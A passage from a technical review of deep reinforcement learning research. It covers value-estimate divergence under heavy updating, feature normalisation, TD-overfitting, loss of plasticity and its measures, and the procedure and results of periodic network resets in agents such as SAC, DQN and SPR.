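Hussing and colleagues tested this by changing the optimiser during priming. Stochastic gradient descent with ordinary momentum, which keeps no average of squared gradients, almost completely removed the divergence. With RMSProp, which keeps only that average, the divergence was larger than with Adam. They used a smoother activation function than usual because the actor became unstable under gradient descent with the standard one. They call the evidence preliminary.

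A rough calculation shows how the average of squares could have this effect. With Adam's usual settings, the average of gradients adjusts over about 10 updates and the average of squares over about 1,000. If an inflated target suddenly makes the gradients much larger and they keep pointing the same way, the numerator adjusts long before the denominator, so Adam's steps are temporarily up to 6.6 times as large as they are once both averages settle. Without the averaging in the numerator, as in RMSProp, the first step would be about 32 times the settled size. This matches the order of the results, but plain gradient descent can also be slow to change value estimates, which may account for some of its stability.

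SAC's built-in defence against overestimation didn't prevent the divergence. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. This helps when one critic's estimate is too high by chance, because the other's probably isn't, but it helps much less when the same feedback loop is pushing both estimates up. Hussing and colleagues therefore regard the divergence as a failure of optimisation, distinct from the well-known overestimation that comes from picking the highest of several noisy estimates.

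### Trying to stop the divergence

If untried actions start the divergence, keeping the actor close to actions in the buffer should weaken it. Hussing and colleagues added an imitation term to the actor's training that penalised the distance between its actions and the stored ones. Divergence during priming became much smaller but didn't disappear. This is good evidence that untried actions play a part, but the penalty isn't a practical cure, because an agent that always imitates its old actions can't explore and nobody knows in advance when the penalty will be necessary.

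They also tried two common regularisers: weight decay, a form of L2 penalty, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Both reduced the divergence, but not enough. Dropout recovered a good part of the final return, while weight decay fell well short. With the smoother activation function, both controlled the estimates better, but dropout lowered performance considerably and weight decay made the estimates too small. In the 2022 priming experiment, by contrast, no strength of L2 penalty helped, although that experiment used a different task and less data.

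Weight decay pulls down weights everywhere, including where the data calls for high values. Hussing and colleagues wanted to stop estimates from exploding without preventing them from rising when the agent improves. Their solution changes one line of the critic. The layers before the last turn a state and action into a list of numbers x, called features, and the last layer multiplies these by its weights w and adds up the results. They rescale the features to length 1 before that final step:

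f(x) = x/‖x‖

Dividing the feature vector x by its length ‖x‖ changes the estimate to w · x/‖x‖, where w is the last layer's weight vector. The estimate then can't be larger than ‖w‖ for any action, even one the agent hasn't tried. The critic can still learn larger values, but only by increasing the last layer's weights, because the earlier layers, where large features would otherwise multiply, no longer control the scale.

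With this change, the estimates didn't diverge even during 100,000 priming updates, and the agent began learning as soon as normal training resumed. The estimates also settled at about the right size. Rewards on these tasks lie between 0 and 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so with γ = 0.99 a typical estimate should be about a tenth of the episode's total reward.

This is the strongest evidence against overfitting as the explanation for the damage from heavy priming. The normalised agent made as many updates on the same amount of data, so if fitting those 1,000 transitions too closely had caused the damage, we would expect that agent to suffer too. But normalisation may also make the critic generalise better, in which case the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

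### Heavy updating without resets

Hussing and colleagues next tested normalisation in ordinary training on 15 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with ten runs of 500,000 steps on each. At both 8 and 32 updates per step, normalised SAC clearly beat plain SAC without resets. With 8 updates per step and no resets, its mean and IQM were comparable to those of plain SAC with 32 updates per step and resets.

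This weakens the case that agents must forget their early learning to keep improving, because the normalised agents kept everything they had learned from their first transitions. The result doesn't show that this early learning was harmless, and normalised SAC still did slightly worse at 32 updates per step than at 8.

Resetting only the actor recovered a meaningful part of that loss, even though normalisation had already dealt with the critic's divergence. Resetting both networks helped further, and normalised SAC with full resets at 32 updates per step had the highest mean and IQM of all the agents compared. Hussing and colleagues conclude that the actor also has a problem, which they did not investigate, and that the critic may have problems other than divergence.

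On hopper-hop, a one-legged hopping task, plain SAC with resets beat normalised SAC. Hussing and colleagues suspected that low value estimates were the cause. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates makes an agent pessimistic, so it may not try actions that would turn out well. Resets could relieve this temporarily by erasing the low estimates. With a single critic, normalised SAC escaped its poor policy and outperformed full resets. But a single critic helped on only a few tasks and made learning unstable on some others, so removing the pessimism everywhere isn't a solution.

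Li and colleagues' results also point to a problem beyond divergence. They had stabilised nearly all the agents in their analysis with the same formula, a year before Hussing and colleagues proposed it as a remedy. Higher replay ratios still lowered returns on almost every task when these agents collected their own data. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Hussing and colleagues mostly studied what happens when value estimates diverge, while Li and colleagues studied failures that persist in critics designed to prevent divergence.

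Bu and colleagues found another drawback when they tested layer normalisation, a related method that rescales the values inside each layer. They trained 32 pairs of agents on Walker2d at 4 updates per step, with the same seed in each pair and layer normalisation in only one of the two agents. Value estimates exploded in 17 of the agents without normalisation and in none of those with it. In the 15 pairs where neither agent's estimates exploded, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without it. Stable value estimates therefore don't guarantee fast learning, at least over the 80,000 steps of this test. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* also uses layer normalisation to stop divergence but notes that the critic can still misjudge untried actions.

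A high replay ratio doesn't always produce divergence either. Bu and colleagues ran 24 agents with standard-sized networks and batches at 16 updates per step, and none diverged within 40,000 steps. All ten agents with larger networks and batches diverged at the same replay ratio.

### The dog tasks

The clearest cases of divergence without heavy updating come from the dog tasks, in which an agent controls a simulated dog with many joints. Standard SAC generally learns almost nothing on them, and Hussing and colleagues found that even with resets it did no better than an agent acting at random. Normalised SAC performed very well across these tasks with only one update per step.

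Reusing data heavily can't have been the main obstacle here, because one update per step is the ordinary replay ratio. Hussing and colleagues conclude that divergence is a major problem for SAC on these tasks. With resets and 8 updates per step, normalised SAC matched TD-MPC2, a strong agent that plans with a learned model of its environment.

Resets probably failed because they depend on the data in the replay buffer. A fresh network can learn from a failed agent's data only if that data contains something useful, as it did in the 2022 transplant experiment. If the estimates diverge before the agent has earned any reward, each new network starts with the same poor data and fails again. This explanation is incomplete, because resets do work on the humanoid tasks, where agents also earn very little at first. Hussing and colleagues suggest that the dog's larger observations make divergence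 worse and that its environment may be harder to explore.

Value estimates diverged much more often where early rewards were small and uninformative. High replay ratios did almost no harm on some tasks, while on others the estimates diverged even at one update per step. The link to early rewards could explain such differences between tasks, which unequal exposure to early data can't.

### TD-overfitting

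Papers have continued to describe the problem as overfitting. *R2R2* (2026), for example, attributes the usual limit of one update per step to overfitting from intensive data reuse. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) use the word differently in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*. While studying how best to divide computing power between larger networks and more updates, they found a failure that they call TD-overfitting.

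Fu and colleagues used BRO and SimbaV2, two later versions of SAC with normalisation built into their networks, and varied the network's width from 256 to 4,096 units and the batch size from 4 to 4,096. Like Li and colleagues, they measured TD error on training and held-out transitions. When a simulated humanoid robot had to crawl, wider networks had lower errors on both sets. They saw "no clear sign of classical overfitting", in which a network with more capacity memorises its training data and does worse on other data.

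The problem appeared in small networks with large batches. Increasing the batch size lowered their training error, but their validation error stopped improving or rose. In wide networks, larger batches usually lowered both errors, unless the batches became extremely large. The number of times an agent draws each transition doesn't explain this difference, because doubling the batch size doubles the draws at any network width.

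Fu and colleagues attribute the problem to poor targets. A small network can't represent many states separately, so correcting its estimate for one transition disturbs its estimates for others. Later updates use some of those estimates in their targets. Larger batches make the gradients less noisy, so the network moves more directly towards inaccurate targets.

To test this, they trained a second, passive critic alongside the main one to predict the main critic's targets without influencing them. If the problem came from how a network fits its targets, a wide passive critic should do well even when the main critic is small, but it did only slightly better than a narrow one. When the main critic was wide, even small passive critics predicted its targets well on held-out data. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the capacity of the network learning from them.

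This partly reconciles the two accounts. It explains how validation TD error can predict failure, as Li and colleagues found, even when the critic hasn't memorised its data. It is also consistent with Hussing and colleagues' view that the problem comes from targets the agent generates itself. In both cases, an update meant to correct one estimate damages others through the weights they share.

TD-overfitting and divergence are different failures, and an agent could easily avoid one and still have the other. Fu and colleagues' agents already had normalised networks, and their symptom was worse predictions on held-out data, not value estimates that grew without limit. Network size also seems to affect the two differently. Wider networks reduced TD-overfitting, but in Bu and colleagues' experiments on critics without normalisation, the agents with wider networks were the ones whose value estimates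 diverged (though they also used larger batches).

Fu and colleagues found that higher replay ratios make TD-overfitting worse, so agents need smaller batches as they make more updates per step. But they didn't vary how heavily an agent trained on its first transitions, and early data has no special role in their theory. The theory can explain why a heavily updated agent learns poor value estimates, but not why damage from the start of training would last after better data arrives. For heavy priming, divergence is the better-supported explanation, because the estimates exploded on familiar data and preventing the explosion restored learning. There is no equally direct explanation for why high replay ratios still harm normalised agents.

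## Loss of plasticity and how it differs from primacy bias

Heavy updating may harm an agent even when its value estimates are stable, because it can leave the network harder to train. Plasticity is a network's ability to change its predictions in response to new information, and loss of plasticity is the decline of that ability after earlier training. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a network as having lost plasticity if it can't reduce its training loss as effectively as a randomly initialised network could. The loss may be temporary, but it can still hurt an agent that has to keep learning from new data.

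### Measuring what a network can still fit

Researchers measure plasticity by pausing an agent's training, copying its network and training the copy on an artificial task. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) took inputs from the agent's stored transitions and gave each one the target a + sin(10⁵ × f₀(x)), where f₀ is a randomly initialised network and a is the agent's average prediction. Multiplying by 10⁵ before taking the sine gives even similar inputs unrelated targets. They trained each copy for 2,000 steps and compared the final losses of copies made at different points in the agent's training.

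Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, changed the task so that each target is a small displacement of the network's own prediction:

y = f(x) + sin ε

For each input, ε is a random number between 0 and 2π. Plasticity is the share of the initial loss that the network can remove in T updates:

P = (loss before − loss after T updates) / loss before

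The loss is the average squared error, and sin² ε averages 0.5, so every network starts with a loss of about 0.5. If training lowers it to 0.1, P = (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8. If the loss stays at 0.5, P is 0. P can be negative when fitting one batch makes the errors on others worse.

Because the displacements are unrelated to the inputs, a network can only fit them by memorising them. P therefore measures whether a network can still fit new targets, but not how well it would predict unseen data. It may also be sensitive to value divergence, since a displacement of at most 1 is probably harder to learn for a network whose estimates have grown into the thousands.

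### Effective rank

A low P doesn't explain what has gone wrong inside the network. From 2020 to 2023, researchers proposed several explanations based on properties that are easier to measure.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the features that feed into the last layer of a value network. They collected the features for many state-action pairs in a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of d independent directions. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

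(σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

If the singular values are 90, 9.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two make up 99.5% of the total, so the effective rank is 2. A low rank means the network represents many different situations in nearly the same way, so it can't easily give them different values.

Kumar and colleagues trained the Atari agent DQN on a fixed set of stored games. The effective rank of its 512 features often fell to between 20 and 100. When agents collected their own data, more updates per step made the rank fall earlier, and returns were lower.

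Bootstrapping seems necessary for this collapse. The rank didn't collapse when Kumar and colleagues trained the network on observed returns instead of its own estimates. In a small grid world, the rank collapsed even when they re-initialised the network before each round of fitting, so the damage must have passed from one network to the next through the targets. A network can therefore lose capacity without any lasting trace of early data in its weights.

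A high rank doesn't guarantee that a network can learn, however. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) proved this for closely related measures of rank in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, using an artificial example. Their network gives two inputs identical features, but the task requires an output of 1 for one of them, −1 for the other and 0 for all the rest. The output weights start at zero, and the corrections for the two inputs cancel exactly, so gradient descent never changes the network, even though its effective rank would be 98 with 100 inputs. Rank measures how many distinctions the network makes, regardless of whether they include the one the task needs.

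### Dormant neurons

In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) counted neurons that have practically stopped responding. A neuron's score is its average activation (ignoring sign) divided by the average for its layer:

s_i = average |h_i| / layer average of |h|

A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose four neurons have average activations of 4, 3, 0.96 and 0.04. Dividing each by the layer average of 2 gives scores of 2, 1.5, 0.48 and 0.02, so with τ = 0.1 only the last neuron is dormant. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU unit that outputs 0 for every input normally passes no gradient back to its incoming weights, so its output tends to stay at 0.

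The share of dormant neurons in DQN rose throughout training, and rose faster at higher replay ratios. Sokar and colleagues traced this mainly to moving targets. Dormancy also increased when the agent learned from a fixed dataset, but it decreased when they fixed the targets as well. In an image classifier, dormant neurons likewise became rarer under fixed labels, and their number jumped each time the researchers shuffled the labels.

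Sokar and colleagues found that removing dormant neurons during training didn't affect the agent's performance. This confirms that those neurons were contributing almost nothing, but not that having fewer working neurons hurt performance. They also took a network with many dormant neurons and trained it to imitate a well-performing agent. This network got worse with training, whereas a fresh one kept improving. That is good evidence that the older network had lost plasticity, but the two networks differed in more ways than dormancy, so the test doesn't isolate dormancy as the cause.

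The score also misses neurons that are active but no longer useful. A ReLU unit whose input is always positive outputs that input unchanged, so it behaves as a linear unit. Lyle and colleagues call such units "zombies" in their 2024 work on the separate causes of plasticity loss. Zombie units still carry gradients, but a network with too many of them can represent only simple functions. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that the score also fails to find neurons that have stopped learning in BRO's network, which has layer normalisation and skip connections.

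The two measures can give opposite results about which neural network is healthier. In *PRIME* (2026), a study of agents that control drone-based communication networks, a standard agent had 40–45% dormant neurons and an effective rank of 9 to 10. An agent with periodic resets had fewer dormant neurons (10–18%) but also a lower rank (about 7). *PRIME* attributes the standard agent's higher rank to noisy activations from its dormant neurons.

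### Weight growth

Weights tend to grow during training. The usual measure of their size is the norm, for which *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) gives the formula

‖θ‖ = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + …)

In networks with layer normalisation, the method that helps prevent value divergence, weight growth lowers the effective learning rate. Multiplying all the weights before a normalised layer by 10 doesn't change its output, but a longer weight vector needs a larger update to turn it in a new direction. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, give the effective rate as η/‖θ‖² under plain gradient descent and η/‖θ‖ under optimisers such as Adam, where η is the learning rate set by the programmer and ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights. A tenfold increase in the norm therefore has the same effect as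 cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 under gradient descent, or 10 under Adam.

They tested this by training a network to memorise random labels for a set of small photographs, then changing the labels and repeating the process 500 times. In a network with layer normalisation, the weights grew, the gradients shrank and performance on later tasks declined. Scaling the weights back to their original norm after each task kept performance at the level of a fresh network, so weight growth was a cause of the decline here. Weight growth may also partly explain why high replay ratios still harm normalised agents, since each extra update can increase the weights further. Some decrease in the effective learning rate is useful, though, because agents learn parts of the value function only when the rate is low enough.

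The weight norm alone is a poor guide to plasticity. A network whose units are all dead gets no gradients, so its weights stop growing even though it can't learn. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) also notes that nothing counteracts weight decay in dormant neurons, so a small norm may partly reflect how many neurons are dormant.

### From single causes to several

Lyle and colleagues (2023) tested these explanations with 128 DQN agents on image classification tasks turned into reinforcement learning, with a reward for naming the right class. They reasoned that if a property causes plasticity loss, it should be related to plasticity in the same way on every task. Feature rank, weight rank, weight norm and the number of dead units all failed this test, because each was associated with higher plasticity on some tasks and lower plasticity on others.

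They suggested that the shape of the loss was more important. As training went on, networks took longer to fit new targets and their progress became more erratic, which we would expect if small changes in the weights cause sharp changes in the loss.

Lyle and colleagues have since revised part of this conclusion. In 2023, they ruled out a possible cause if its relationship to plasticity loss changed direction. By 2024, they had concluded that weight growth can cause plasticity loss without being consistently related to it, because dead units both prevent learning and stop the weights from growing. They also argued that plasticity loss has several independent causes, so it can still occur after one of them is fixed.

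One cause they added, large targets, is especially relevant to value learning. They trained networks on random targets with a constant added, then gave them new targets to fit. The larger the constant had been, the worse the networks fit the new targets. Value estimates can be large even when they are accurate, so learning them might make a network harder to train, and diverging estimates would be much worse.

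Rank, dormancy and weight norm are therefore now better understood as possible symptoms than as explanations. Wang and colleagues propose a new measure, "optimization readiness", which combines the strength of the gradient with its consistency across batches. In two standard tests, it predicted more reliably than the older measures how well networks would learn, but neither test involved reinforcement learning. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) still describes the causal mechanisms of plasticity loss as not clearly identified.

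### Telling loss of plasticity from primacy bias

Primacy bias is overfitting to early data that impairs later learning, while loss of plasticity is a decline in the network's ability to fit new data. Researchers often discuss the two problems together, but either could occur without the other.

A network that has to memorise hundreds of sets of random labels can lose plasticity gradually, without the first set having any special effect. Conversely, a network might fit new data well but still make worse predictions because of what it learned first. This can happen with warm-starting, where a classifier trains on part of a dataset before it gets the rest. It may then classify unseen images less accurately than a classifier that had all the data from the beginning.

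To tell loss of plasticity from primacy bias in an agent, we could train two copies on the same stream of experience for the same number of updates. One copy would make many of its updates on the first few thousand transitions, and the other would make them later. We would then measure P for both copies and for a fresh network, along with their errors on held-out transitions.

If the copy with heavy early training made worse predictions but had the same P as the fresh network, it would have primacy bias without loss of plasticity. If P fell equally in both copies, the network would have lost plasticity, but not especially because of early data. If P fell much further in the copy with heavy early training, that copy would have both primacy bias and loss of plasticity.

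The success of resets can't show whether the problem is primacy bias or loss of plasticity, because a reset both removes what the network learned from early data and restores its plasticity. The 2022 transplant experiment has the same limitation, since it also used a fresh network.

### Plasticity loss under noise

Bordne and Biedenkapp looked for a link between early data and plasticity by adding noise to an agent's environment. Random errors that average to zero should cancel out over a long run if the agent gives all its experience equal weight, but errors in early transitions could have a lasting effect if it gives those transitions too much weight. They therefore predicted that methods that preserve plasticity would help more as the noise increased.

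They trained SAC for a million steps on humanoid-walk, quadruped-run and walker-run, adding noise to either the agent's observations or its actions. They used replay ratios of 1, 4 and 8, with five random seeds for each setting. They compared plain SAC with three variants: one with layer normalisation, one with resets of the actor, critics and optimiser every 200,000 steps, and one with both. The comparisons use each method's best replay ratio.

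Across the three tasks, the advantage of resets grew with observation noise, as predicted. Resets alone also did better than resets with layer normalisation at every level of observation noise. With action noise, agents with resets still beat plain SAC, but their advantage didn't grow.

The growing advantage did not appear on every task. The gains were largest on quadruped-run. On humanoid-walk, all four methods had similar returns at the highest observation noise level, and on walker-run no variant improved on plain SAC. Bordne and Biedenkapp also scaled the scores separately for each noise level, because noise lowers the best achievable score. This is reasonable, but it makes a small difference in return count for more when the noise is high.

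The relationship between plasticity and performance varied by task. On quadruped-run, most runs that did no better than random had lost nearly all their plasticity, and noise made this outcome more common. The trend was weaker on humanoid-walk, where many agents failed despite only mild plasticity loss. On walker-run, the easiest task, noise by contrast left the networks more plastic on average, and runs with higher plasticity scored slightly lower. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that noise keeps the agent from settling too early on a simple way of moving.

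The timing of the loss provides the best evidence that the start of training matters. On the two harder tasks, with a replay ratio of 4 and the highest observation noise, plasticity fell most sharply very early in training. It fell again after each reset, but by less each time, and with resets alone the later falls became negligible. A freshly reset network is as new as it was at step 0, so newness alone can't explain the large first drop. By the first reset, however, the buffer holds 200,000 transitions, many of them from a more capable policy. The early loss could therefore come from having too little data, from having poor data, or from unstable targets while data is both scarce and poor.

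Value divergence was the main problem in the worst case, quadruped-run with the highest observation noise, where plain SAC's largest value estimates grew dramatically and training never recovered. These estimates did not grow comparably on humanoid-walk, where the methods differed less. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that keeping value learning stable matters more for SAC in noisy environments than preventing overfitting to early samples, which by itself tends to cause only gradual declines.

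They did not directly test whether agents give too much weight to early samples, and acknowledge that they didn't verify this mechanism. One result counts against the mechanism, because noise generally didn't do more harm at higher replay ratios, where we would expect more overfitting to noisy early data. A more direct test would add noise only to early transitions in some runs and only to later ones in others.

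### Fitting new data without new features

A network could still be able to fit new targets but learn nothing useful from them. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) propose in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that early training causes primacy bias in this way. They use the term broadly, for any case where early data makes a network generalise worse later, including warm-starting.

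Their proposal depends on a distinction between "lazy" and "rich" learning. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little, relative to their size, that the network behaves like a linear model built around its starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) acts as a fixed set of features, and training changes only how the network combines them. In the rich regime, the features themselves change. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) lists initial weight size and learning rate among the factors that determine a network's regime.

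Suppose the can-collecting robot's first cans were all in the kitchen, and its network has learned to recognise kitchens but not cans. When cans appear elsewhere, a network learning in the lazy regime can fit the new rewards by memorising where the robot found them. It would make few errors on its stored data but couldn't guide the robot in a new office. A network learning in the rich regime could instead develop a feature for cans.

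Lyle and colleagues base the idea on grokking, in which a network memorises its training data quickly but only much later starts to get new examples right. Earlier research explained grokking as a move from lazy to rich learning, in which the network replaces the random features it starts with. Lyle and colleagues suggest that replacing features learned from early data involves the same process. If so, whatever speeds up grokking should also reduce primacy bias.

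They tested this by raising the effective learning rate partway through training, which they call re-warming. Their first network learned addition modulo 117 from 20% of the possible sums. Networks on this task usually fitted the training data almost perfectly within a thousand steps but couldn't do the other sums. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 changed the features and produced grokking, even after hundreds of thousands of steps, while raising it to 0.001 did neither. Changing the features wasn't always enough, as a network with layer normalisation also needed a form of weight decay to generalise.

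The warm-starting experiment is closer to primacy bias because the network had to replace features it had learned. Lyle and colleagues trained image classifiers on 10%, 50% or 100% of a dataset for 70 passes, then on the full dataset for another 70. They tracked how many units switched between zero and non-zero outputs, and how much a layer's responses to different images changed relative to each other. When they re-warmed the learning rate and kept the weights from growing, all the networks reached the same final accuracy, regardless of how much data they had started with. Networks whose weights could grow received updates of similar size, but their features changed less in the second phase and they didn't catch up. This supports the idea that early training can do harm by reducing how much features change in later training.

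The evidence from reinforcement learning is less direct. On Atari games with heavy updating, repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate improved DQN's scores in several games, but training was unstable in others. Cycling the rate only for the first 40 million frames and then keeping it low gave large, consistent improvements for DQN and Rainbow, a stronger agent built on DQN. These improvements don't establish that the agents had been stuck with early features, because changing the learning rate also affects how well an agent fits its value estimates.

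The proposal also suggests that P could miss one kind of primacy bias. A lazy network with enough fixed features could memorise random displacements and get a high P, even if it had stopped learning features that would help it with new data. To identify this kind of primacy bias, researchers would need to measure feature change and held-out error as well as P, and compare agents that differ only in their early training.

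## Periodic resets: procedure, results and limits

Overfitting, value divergence and loss of plasticity all damage an agent's weights. A reset reinitializes those weights but keeps the experience in the replay buffer, so it can work without anyone knowing which of these problems the agent has.

### The procedure

Nikishin and colleagues add resets to an ordinary replay-based agent as follows:

1. Train the agent as usual, storing its transitions in the replay buffer.
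2. After a fixed number of steps, replace the weights of the chosen layers with new random ones, drawn from the same distribution as at the start of training.
3. Do the same to the matching layers of any target networks, and clear the optimiser's running averages for those weights.
4. Leave the replay buffer as it is.
5. Resume normal training at once, and repeat from step 2 when the next reset is due.

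Without step 3, the new critic would learn from the old target network's estimates. Under step 5, the agent acts again without extra training, so its score falls sharply after each reset and then recovers.

The choice of layers and the interval differ between the three agents.

| Agent | Layers re-initialised | Steps between resets | Steps in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
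| SAC | All | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 500,000 to 2,000,000 |

SPR and SAC therefore go through four resets before a run ends.

### Why the agent recovers quickly

On cheetah-run, where SAC made 32 updates per step, the score returned to its earlier level within a few thousand steps of each reset. Even 3,000 steps at that replay ratio allow 96,000 updates. The new network also trains on at least 200,000 stored transitions, whereas the original network started with an almost empty buffer.

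Nikishin and colleagues compare the replay buffer to a model of the environment because it records what followed each action the agent took. SPR and DrQ also keep their earlier layers, which turn images into features, through each reset, so the new layers only have to learn how to use those features.

To test how much the buffer matters, Nikishin and colleagues emptied it at every reset of DrQ. The agent then had to learn almost from scratch each time, without the data it had collected before the reset, and it performed far worse.

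A reset also evens out exposure to old data, because the new network hasn't been trained on samples drawn from the buffer before the reset. ICLR Blogposts' *It's Time to Move On* illustrates the benefit with a small task in which a DQN agent had 1,000 attempts to cross a two-by-two grid without falling into a hole. The first 200 attempts used one map, and the rest used another with a different correct first move. From attempt 400 onwards, the buffer contained more data from the second map than from the first. An agent without resets came to prefer the correct first move for the second map only after attempt 800, while an agent with resets did so at around attempt 500. The early data in this task was misleading, which isn't normally the case in the 2022 experiments, but the example shows how a reset brings a network back into line with the contents of its buffer.

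### Scores with and without resets

Nikishin and colleagues tested SPR on 26 Atari games, SAC on 10 DeepMind Control Suite tasks and DrQ on 19. The table gives the interquartile mean (IQM) for each agent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Agent | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |
| SAC | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
| DrQ | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |

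For SPR and DrQ, the intervals with and without resets are well apart. For SAC, they overlap between 549 and 609, which weakens the evidence for a real difference but doesn't rule one out. Nikishin and colleagues also chose the SAC tasks because SAC needs a lot of training to learn them. It learns many others in the suite within a few thousand steps, so the average gain over the whole suite would probably be smaller.

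Each figure is the method's best result over several replay ratios and target lengths, so the agents in the two columns may differ in more than whether they were reset. SAC's best result without resets came at 1 update per step, and its best result with resets came at 9. Resetting takes almost no computing time, but the SAC agent with resets, which scored higher, did nine times as many updates per step.

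The effect of resets also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Resets lowered SPR's score in 8 of the 26 Atari games, including Pong, where it fell from 2.1 to −9.0. SPR's mean score rose from 0.578 to 0.911, a much larger increase than in its IQM, but more than half of the increase in the mean came from one game, Up N Down, where the raw score rose from 8,873 to 60,185.

On cheetah-run, resets brought no major benefit. SAC already succeeded consistently at 32 updates per step, so the resets only added brief drops in its score.

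### Replay ratios and n-step targets

Nikishin and colleagues expected resets to help most in the settings where overfitting is most likely. They varied the replay ratio and n, the number of stored rewards that an n-step target adds up before it uses the agent's own estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

With n = 1, the n-step target is the ordinary TD target. At γ = 0.99, the value estimate in the target has a weight of 0.99 for n = 1 and 0.82 for n = 20. A larger n produces noisier targets, and Nikishin and colleagues reasoned that a network would overfit to these more easily.

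The table shows SAC's IQM without resets and then with them.

| Updates per step | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 → 401 | 452 → 431 | 399 → 434 |
| 9 | 459 → 628 | 413 → 656 | 392 → 597 |
| 32 | 301 → 651 | 342 → 642 | 291 → 588 |
| 128 | 149 → 584 | not tested | not tested |
| 256 | 39 → 520 | not tested | not tested |

The benefit of resets depended heavily on the replay ratio. With one-step targets, resets more than doubled SAC's score at 32 updates per step, and the intervals don't overlap. At 256 updates per step, SAC learned almost nothing without resets, but with them it scored slightly higher than plain SAC at its best setting. SPR showed the same trend on a smaller scale, with a gain of more than 40% at 4 updates per step. The trend persisted when Nikishin and colleagues doubled SPR's data, so it isn't limited to runs of 100,000 steps.

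At 1 update per step, SAC scored about 20% lower with resets than without them. The intervals overlap (308–497 with resets, 389–609 without), so the drop may be partly chance, but it conflicts with the ICLR Blogposts statement that an agent at worst returns to its pre-reset level. An agent that makes few updates has little damage to undo and relearns slowly. In the 200,000 steps between resets, it makes 200,000 updates, compared with 6.4 million at a replay ratio of 32.

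The number of updates per step at which plain SAC starts to get worse varies between studies. In the table, its score falls steadily as updates per step increase from 1 to 32. *AltNet* (2025), which also used the DeepMind Control Suite, reports that SAC improved between 1 and 8 updates per step and got much worse only at 32.

The results for n-step targets are less clear. SPR gained up to 40% from resets at n = 20 and nothing at n = 3, as Nikishin and colleagues had predicted. With 9 updates per step, SAC gained 37% at n = 1 and between 50% and 60% at larger values of n. But with 32 updates per step the order reversed, and SAC gained most (116%) at n = 1.

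This reversal may reflect two different problems. A larger n makes the agent rely less on its own estimates, which should make runaway estimates less likely. If resets only fixed divergence, they should therefore help less as n grows. They helped SPR more, so that agent must have had another problem. The pattern for SAC at 32 updates per step, where Hussing and colleagues later observed divergence on humanoid-run, is closer to what divergence would produce. However, the differences between the SAC scores are too small relative to their intervals to show whether divergence was the cause.

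Besides changing the noise in the targets, a larger n ties the value estimates more closely to old behaviour, because the stored rewards come from whatever policy the agent was following at the time. Resets might help at large n for that reason rather than because the targets are noisy.

### Which parts of the agent to reset

The best number of layers to re-initialise depends on the agent. SPR did best when Nikishin and colleagues re-initialised only its last layer. Re-initialising the last two was slightly worse, and re-initialising the whole network noticeably hurt performance. For DrQ, re-initialising the last three layers was slightly better than re-initialising only the last one. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that features are harder to learn in Atari games than in the Control Suite, so SPR loses more when it has to relearn them. SAC takes joint positions directly as input, so its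 whole network can be re-initialised.

These results don't show which layers are damaged. SPR may do badly after a full reset because its early layers were undamaged, or because relearning them takes longer than the 20,000 steps between resets.

In DrQ, resetting the critic alone produced most of the effect, but resetting the actor, critic and target critic together worked most reliably across tasks. The critic may matter more because the layers that process DrQ's images learn only from the critic's errors. Nikishin and colleagues also tried re-initialising each weight with probability one half, which did no better than resetting whole layers and sometimes did worse.

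Two further tests rule out unlucky initial weights and outdated optimiser averages as the reasons resets help. In the first, each reset restored DrQ's original random weights, and the agent did almost exactly as well as with new ones. In the second, Nikishin and colleagues cleared the optimiser's running averages but kept the network's weights, which had no effect. Replacing the weights while keeping the averages worked about as well as a normal reset. With Adam's usual settings, old gradients fade from the averages within about 1,000 updates anyway.

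The first reset of DrQ usually brought the largest gain. On some tasks one reset was enough, while on others the agent needed resets throughout training to perform its best. Nikishin and colleagues recommend between 3 and 10 resets per run. Bordne and Biedenkapp, who found the sharpest loss of plasticity at the start of training, raise the possibility of resetting often at first and less often later.

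Standard remedies for overfitting were not an adequate substitute for resets. Nikishin and colleagues tried four L2 penalty strengths and two dropout rates in ordinary training, and reported the best result for each method.

| Agent | Unmodified | L2 penalty | Dropout | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 501 | 412 | 219 | 656 |
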